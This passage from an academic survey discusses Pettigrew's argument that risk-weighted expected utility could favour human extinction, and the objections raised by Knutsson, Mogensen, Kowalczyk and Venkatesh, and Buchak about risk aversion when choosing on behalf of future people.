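Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, reaches a similar recommendation without REU, starting from the ethics of imposing risks on other people. We may put pedestrians at slightly greater risk by driving a little less carefully than usual to get an injured stranger to hospital, but not merely to make someone's pleasure more intense. Exposing people to a risk of extreme suffering is especially hard to justify when they have not agreed to it and the benefit goes to others without relieving anything bad.

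Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least not increase it. The Happy Future Fund, as Pettigrew models it, does not meet this condition because it makes the long miserable future slightly more likely. Knutsson's own examples of promising measures are moral improvement and helping the victims of war in ways that prevent further conflict, which are close to the direct work that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh recommend. An advantage of this approach, for readers who distrust tiny probabilities, is that it does not depend on an exponent. But if we applied the principle strictly, it would prohibit a great deal, since almost anything that helps humanity survive might add to the risk of later suffering.

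*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, which makes reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a comparable permanent loss) the sole priority for altruists who care equally about all times. That focus would make sense if the likely futures fell into two groups of very different value. The paper objects that many interventions could substantially change the long-term future without reducing existential risk, which would give a donor more options than Pettigrew's three.

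*S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* makes priorities depend on how likely one thinks different futures are. If extinction and a moderately good future are both likely, and astronomically good and bad futures are almost impossible, preventing extinction looks very important. The break-even condition gives the same result, because when p and s are close enough to zero, only the moderately good future matters, and a risk-averse donor wants humanity to survive.

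*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* gives its author's impression that, over the last few years, longtermists have turned from events that would kill everyone to dangers such as extreme concentration of power. The author finds the change confusing, partly because few people have written down the reasons for it. Pettigrew's model suggests one possible reason, since its long miserable future may come about when a small oligarchy enslaves everyone else.

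## Should we be risk averse when choosing for future people?

Pettigrew's argument depends on plausible probabilities, but it also assumes that REU is a sound guide to moral choice and that donors have good reason to apply a risk-averse version of it to other people's lives. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

### Is REU a sound guide?

A common complaint about theories like Buchak's is that they can lead someone to make a series of choices certain to turn out worse than another series she could have made. Pettigrew illustrates this with Sheila, the risk-averse birdwatcher. Suppose she is planning two trips, with different species on each. On Monday she chooses between a certain 49 new species and a reserve where she will see 100 if the migration has started and none if it has not. On Tuesday she chooses between another certain 49 and a reserve where she will see 100 if the migration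 has not started and none if it has. If she considers each choice by itself, she takes the certain 49 both times and sees 98 species. The two risky reserves together would have given her 100 whether or not the migration had started.

Pettigrew's reply depends on what Sheila knows on Monday. If she doesn't know that Tuesday's choice is coming, she is no worse off than an expected utility maximiser who makes one bet, receives new evidence, and then makes a second bet that guarantees a loss overall. If she does know, she can plan ahead. After a safe choice on Monday, she would make the safe choice again on Tuesday and see 98 species. After a risky choice on Monday, she would choose the other risky reserve on Tuesday, because it would guarantee her a total of 100, while the safe one would leave her with an even chance of 49 or 149. On Monday she is therefore choosing between 98 and 100 species,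 so she makes the risky choice.

This answers the complaint about Sheila. It also means she can't evaluate a gamble without considering which other gambles she will face. This makes little difference for extinction, because Pettigrew's donor has no second gamble that would cancel out the long miserable future.

In a case from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, planning ahead causes the problem. There are civilisations on our planet and on a neighbouring one. There is a 70% chance that both become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance that both become dystopias, worth −100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. With r(x) = x², letting civilisation continue on one planet is worth (0.49 × 100) − (0.51 × 100) = −2, so we would prefer that planet to be extinct. Humanity will therefore end itself at some point. It can do so now, or it can first wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and prevent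 civilisation there too, which it has a 50% chance of being able to do.

Extinction now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, even though waiting ought to be better, since it might let us remove a gamble we consider unacceptable. Waiting halves the probability of both utopia and dystopia on the other planet, but it cuts the weight of utopia to a quarter (from 0.49 to about 0.12) and the weight of dystopia only to a little over half (from 0.51 to about 0.28). Milder risk aversion can produce the same ranking. With k = 1.5 and a 62% chance of utopia, extinction now is worth about −2.4 and waiting about −9.8.

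Decision theorists already knew that REU can lead people to refuse free information. Buchak defends such refusals by arguing that information can be misleading, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that waiting for a new ability carries no such risk. They leave open whether the case is a strong reason to abandon REU. But the case does remove one ordinary reason for delaying extinction, namely that humanity might later be able to prevent disasters elsewhere.

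Some readers of Pettigrew's paper think its conclusion about extinction is the best objection to REU. Much of the theory's appeal is that it fits the judgements of ordinary risk-averse people, and most of them would think it insane to end the world to avoid a one in 10 million risk of a terrible future. Pettigrew has replied that expected utility theory fares no better, because it can require us to raise the chance of a billion-year future by one in 100 trillion rather than save a million lives now. He adds that ordinary people may be rejecting the total hedonist view of value rather than the decision rule.

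The first part of this reply is fair, but it doesn't restore REU's advantage. Defenders of expected utility theory usually argue from general principles of consistency, so they can accept some strange results. A theory that relies on our intuitions about cases like Sheila's loses more support when it conflicts with them. The second part is weaker, since someone can reject hedonism and still think the worst future would be as bad as the best would be good.

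Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, traces a rival explanation of the Allais preferences to Howard Raiffa's work in the 1960s. People may refuse the gamble because they would bitterly regret losing a guaranteed million. If we count that regret as part of the outcome, expected utility theory can allow their choice. On this explanation, risk aversion should have little place in decisions about the far future, where a donor's own regret matters very little compared with everyone else's welfare.

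### Whose attitude to risk?

Suppose REU is correct and people may reasonably differ in how risk averse they are. In her survey *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Johanna Thoma asks whether someone choosing for others may use any rational attitude to risk, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the attitudes of the people affected. In *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019), Snowden argues that they must be risk neutral. People may be risk averse about their own welfare, on this view, but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. A donor who accepts this view would give to Pettigrew's Happy Future Fund and have no preference among Buchak's three programmes.

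Buchak leaves the choice of risk attitude open in her article on charitable giving, but in 2017 she published a Risk Principle for choices made for one other person. Under this principle, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. "Reasonable" is narrower than "rational" here, because an attitude can be coherent and still too extreme to impose on anyone.

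Buchak suggests, as a rough limit, that one may care five times as much about the worse half of the possible consequences as about the better half. The better half then gets a weight of one sixth, so r(0.5) = 1/6 and the exponent k is about 2.6.

In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak extends this reasoning to future people, whose attitudes to risk we don't know. She concludes that climate policy should give more weight to the worse possible consequences, though still some weight to the better ones. If we apply the same default to Pettigrew's 2024 model, extinction easily ranks as the best option, since an exponent of about 1.41 is enough to produce that result.

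Pettigrew thinks Buchak's default is too cautious. It would forbid us to take a risk for an acquaintance even if the chance that they would object were only one in a million. Extended to groups, it would forbid a government to build nuclear power stations if the most cautious reasonable citizen opposed them. He also limits the principle to choices that might harm someone. For example, I do nothing wrong if I book a cautious friend a holiday in a city that will be either good or wonderful, instead of one that is sure to be very good.

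Under Pettigrew's amended principle, we should combine the attitudes to risk that the affected people have, or might have according to our evidence, and give extra weight to the more risk-averse ones. He supports this with the case of eight hikers roped together on a mountain. Their leader must decide whether to climb a dangerous section, where a fall would badly injure them all, and she has no time to consult the others. All eight agree about the probabilities and about how good or bad each outcome would be. Five would go on and three would turn back, only because their attitudes to risk differ. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

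The second version of his argument applies this to all of humanity. Most people today are risk averse, and he expects the same of future populations. A donor who decides on their behalf should therefore be risk averse too, even if she would willingly take risks with her own life. If the combined attitude is risk averse enough, everyone ought to support the Quiet End Foundation.

### How much risk aversion does a group have?

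Pettigrew doesn't say exactly how to combine people's attitudes to risk. As an illustration, he suggests a weighted average of their risk functions, with larger weights for the more risk averse. He doesn't apply this to his own model, where it counts against his argument. An option's REU under the averaged function is the same weighted average of its REUs under each person's function, and the best future is so valuable that the REUs of risk-neutral people dominate that average.

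With the 2024 numbers, donating to the Quiet End Foundation loses about 1,001 million units under risk neutrality. It gains 8.9 million with an exponent of k = 1.5, and about 24 million at Buchak's limit of k = 2.6. So if risk-neutral people receive more than about 2.3% of the weight, the group's risk function favours the Happy Future Fund, even if everyone else is at Buchak's limit. If everyone else has an exponent of 1.5, risk-neutral people need less than 1% of the weight.

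Averaging the exponents would give a different answer. If k = 1 and k = 2.6 each got half the weight, the average would be 1.8, which is enough to favour extinction. The claim that everyone should hasten extinction therefore depends on which method of averaging we use, and the hikers example doesn't help us choose.

Pettigrew considers whether future people might become less risk averse. Scarcity and life in small groups may have made caution useful during human evolution, and a long happy future might have neither. He replies that this change would take a long time. He also says that the people who welcomed risk would be the lucky ones, so we should give still more weight to the risk-averse people who would suffer in the bad outcome. But the risk function already gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Pettigrew counts those outcomes again when he selects the risk function, and he needs a separate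 argument for doing so.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question whether risk-averse attitudes should get extra weight. We could instead give equal weight to all reasonable attitudes, or call one option better only if every reasonable attitude ranks it higher. Under the second rule, neither of Pettigrew's charities would be better than the other, because risk-neutral and very risk-averse people rank them in opposite orders.

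They also offer another explanation of the hikers case, which is that the leader should turn back because going on would expose the others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor knows nothing about the patient's general attitude to risk. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation, since the patient might be very risk averse. The appeal to consent also explains why we may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew can allow the ticket only because he has limited his principle to harm, and it is then simpler to appeal to harm directly.

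Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that a duty to avoid such risks explains our intuitions better, without insisting that the duty exists. If they are right, the hikers example gives us no reason to average the attitudes of future people. Such a duty wouldn't obviously favour either charity, since future people cannot consent to a risk of misery and many people alive today would refuse to consent to extinction.

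### When a choice changes who will exist

Future people raise a further difficulty because what we do now affects who they will be and how they will feel about risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe someone who could have a child during her turbulent twenties or her stable thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up risk averse. The later child, a different person, would be sure of a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk.

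If she has the earlier child, the only attitude she needs to consult is cautious and favours having waited. If she waits, the later child's attitude favours the gamble she turned down. Whichever she chooses, the principle implies that she should have chosen the other option.

We might avoid this by judging each option according to the attitudes of the people who would exist if we took it, but that raises a different problem. Suppose parents can settle in a pleasant suburb, where their child would grow up risk averse, or in a slightly less pleasant city centre, where they would have a different child who would grow up risk seeking. Either child has an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, but the city child's life would be slightly worse in both cases. Judged by each child's own attitude to risk, the city child's gamble has the higher value, so on this approach the parents should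 choose the city, even though it offers worse prospects.

Pettigrew proposes that when we are uncertain which population will exist, we should avoid a risky option if the risk attitudes of every possible population would lead us to avoid it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be risk averse. They expect the puzzles to return even if all were, because some would be more risk averse than others. Buchak's default avoids this problem when we know nothing about future people's risk attitudes, because it sets the same level of caution whoever comes to exist.

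### What respect for other people's attitudes requires

Mogensen's objection starts with a fixed group of people. There are two ways to use their attitudes to risk. We can add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and apply a risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does. Or we can calculate what a gamble is worth to each person, using that person's own risk function, and then add up the results. Under expected utility theory the two methods agree, provided everyone uses the same probabilities. Under REU they can disagree, as Mogensen shows with a lottery of 100 tickets and two people, Afryea and Beom-seok:

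| Option | Person | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| E | Beom-seok | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| F | Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| F | Beom-seok | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Both people have the Allais preferences, so both prefer F. It gives Afryea $1 million for certain, and it gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. But on every ticket, E and F pay the same two sums and differ only in who gets which. If money does both people equal good, each ticket therefore yields the same total welfare under E as under F. Anyone who applies a risk function to the totals must then be indifferent between E and F, whatever the function.

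Buchak defends the Risk Principle by saying that we should take a risk for other people only if none of them could reasonably reject it. Mogensen argues that this reasoning clearly favours F, which both people want. Consequentialists cannot agree that F is better, because its outcomes are no better than those of E. If respect for people's attitudes requires choosing F, that requirement belongs to a non-consequentialist theory, such as T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which we must be able to justify our acts to each person they affect. Pettigrew, however, addresses his argument to total utilitarians.

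Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use a similar case to argue that a person's attitude to risk doesn't reflect what is in that person's interests. They conclude that we have little reason to defer to that attitude, except perhaps when we act as someone's legal proxy or elected representative.

Pettigrew answered an early draft of Mogensen's paper in a blog post, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). He argues that utilitarianism does not tell us which probabilities or which risk function to use when several are rational. We can instead choose probabilities and a risk function that we can justify to the people affected. We mainly have to justify our choice of risk function to them, rather than the act itself.

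Pettigrew accepts that this can mean overruling everyone. Suppose two risk-averse people, Asa and Bea, could either have 2 units of welfare each for certain, or face a gamble in which one gets 5 and the other gets nothing, and who gets the 5 depends on the stock market. Both prefer the certain 2. But the gamble is sure to produce a total of 5 instead of 4, so a total utilitarian must choose it. Pettigrew would tell Asa and Bea that they were each thinking about their own welfare, while the decision was about the total.

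A utilitarian could reasonably say that to Asa and Bea, because the gamble produces more welfare. The same reply doesn't work for Afryea and Beom-seok, because E produces no more welfare than F. Mogensen adds that we could not defend choosing E by saying that we had used their own risk function, because every other risk function would also have permitted E. Pettigrew could use their preference to break the tie, but if E gave one of them an extra dollar whichever ticket came up, his method would require E. Mogensen also argues that if pursuing the good is the only source of moral reasons, consequentialists have no reason to favour the risk functions of the people affected over any other.

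One alternative is to calculate what each option is worth to each person and add up the results. But some future people will exist only if certain things happen. Mogensen holds that someone who does not exist has no level of welfare, not even zero. If so, we cannot calculate what a gamble is worth to a person who might never exist. We could count only the people who are certain to exist, but then respect for risk attitudes would have almost no bearing on the long-term future.

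Some philosophers do give non-existence a welfare level of zero. Mogensen finds this incredible, and combining it with REU would also give extreme results. Suppose a possible person has a one in a trillion chance of existing and, if they exist, a 99% chance of a good life and a 1% chance of a bad one. At k = 1.5, the bad life gets about 15,000 times as much weight as the good one, because both are so unlikely. If we added up the results for everyone who might exist, a small proportion of bad lives could make even a mostly happy future look worse than extinction.

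Mogensen also tests a more careful repair. For each possible population, we calculate what an option is worth to each person if that population exists, and add up the results. We then apply REU to the uncertainty about which population will exist. In an example that Mogensen credits to Timothy Luke Williamson, a gamble with three equally likely outcomes is worth 6.67 by this method. Adding an extra person whose life is worth living to one of the outcomes lowers the gamble's value to 4.56. The extra person makes the populations in two of the outcomes the same, so the method groups those outcomes together and applies the risk function twice.

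Mogensen's objection applies to the claim that respect for others requires everyone to be risk averse. It does not refute the first version of Pettigrew's argument, in which risk-averse donors use their own attitude to risk. But those donors would impose that attitude on billions of other people, which Buchak's principle was meant to prevent.

### Buchak's recent defence

Buchak returned to this problem in July 2026, in the Jack Smart Lecture at the Australian National University. According to the abstract, the cautious default needs a justification and involves a puzzling asymmetry. It seems wrong to expose someone to a risk without consent, but permissible to deny them the chance of an equally large benefit. She argues that connecting choices under risk with the distribution of benefits and burdens among people can justify the default and explain the asymmetry. Earlier that month, Buchak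 (2026) presented a general scheme based on the same connection, both for cases where we know a person's attitude to risk and for cases where we don't.

One natural way to connect risk and distribution is to say that we should give extra weight to scenarios in which a person would be badly off, much as we owe extra weight to people who are badly off. That would support a cautious default without surveying future people's attitudes. But it would be awkward for Pettigrew's argument, which is addressed to total utilitarians, who give no extra weight to the worse off. If the principles for risk and distribution must match, total utilitarians should be risk neutral when choosing for others and prefer the Happy Future Fund.
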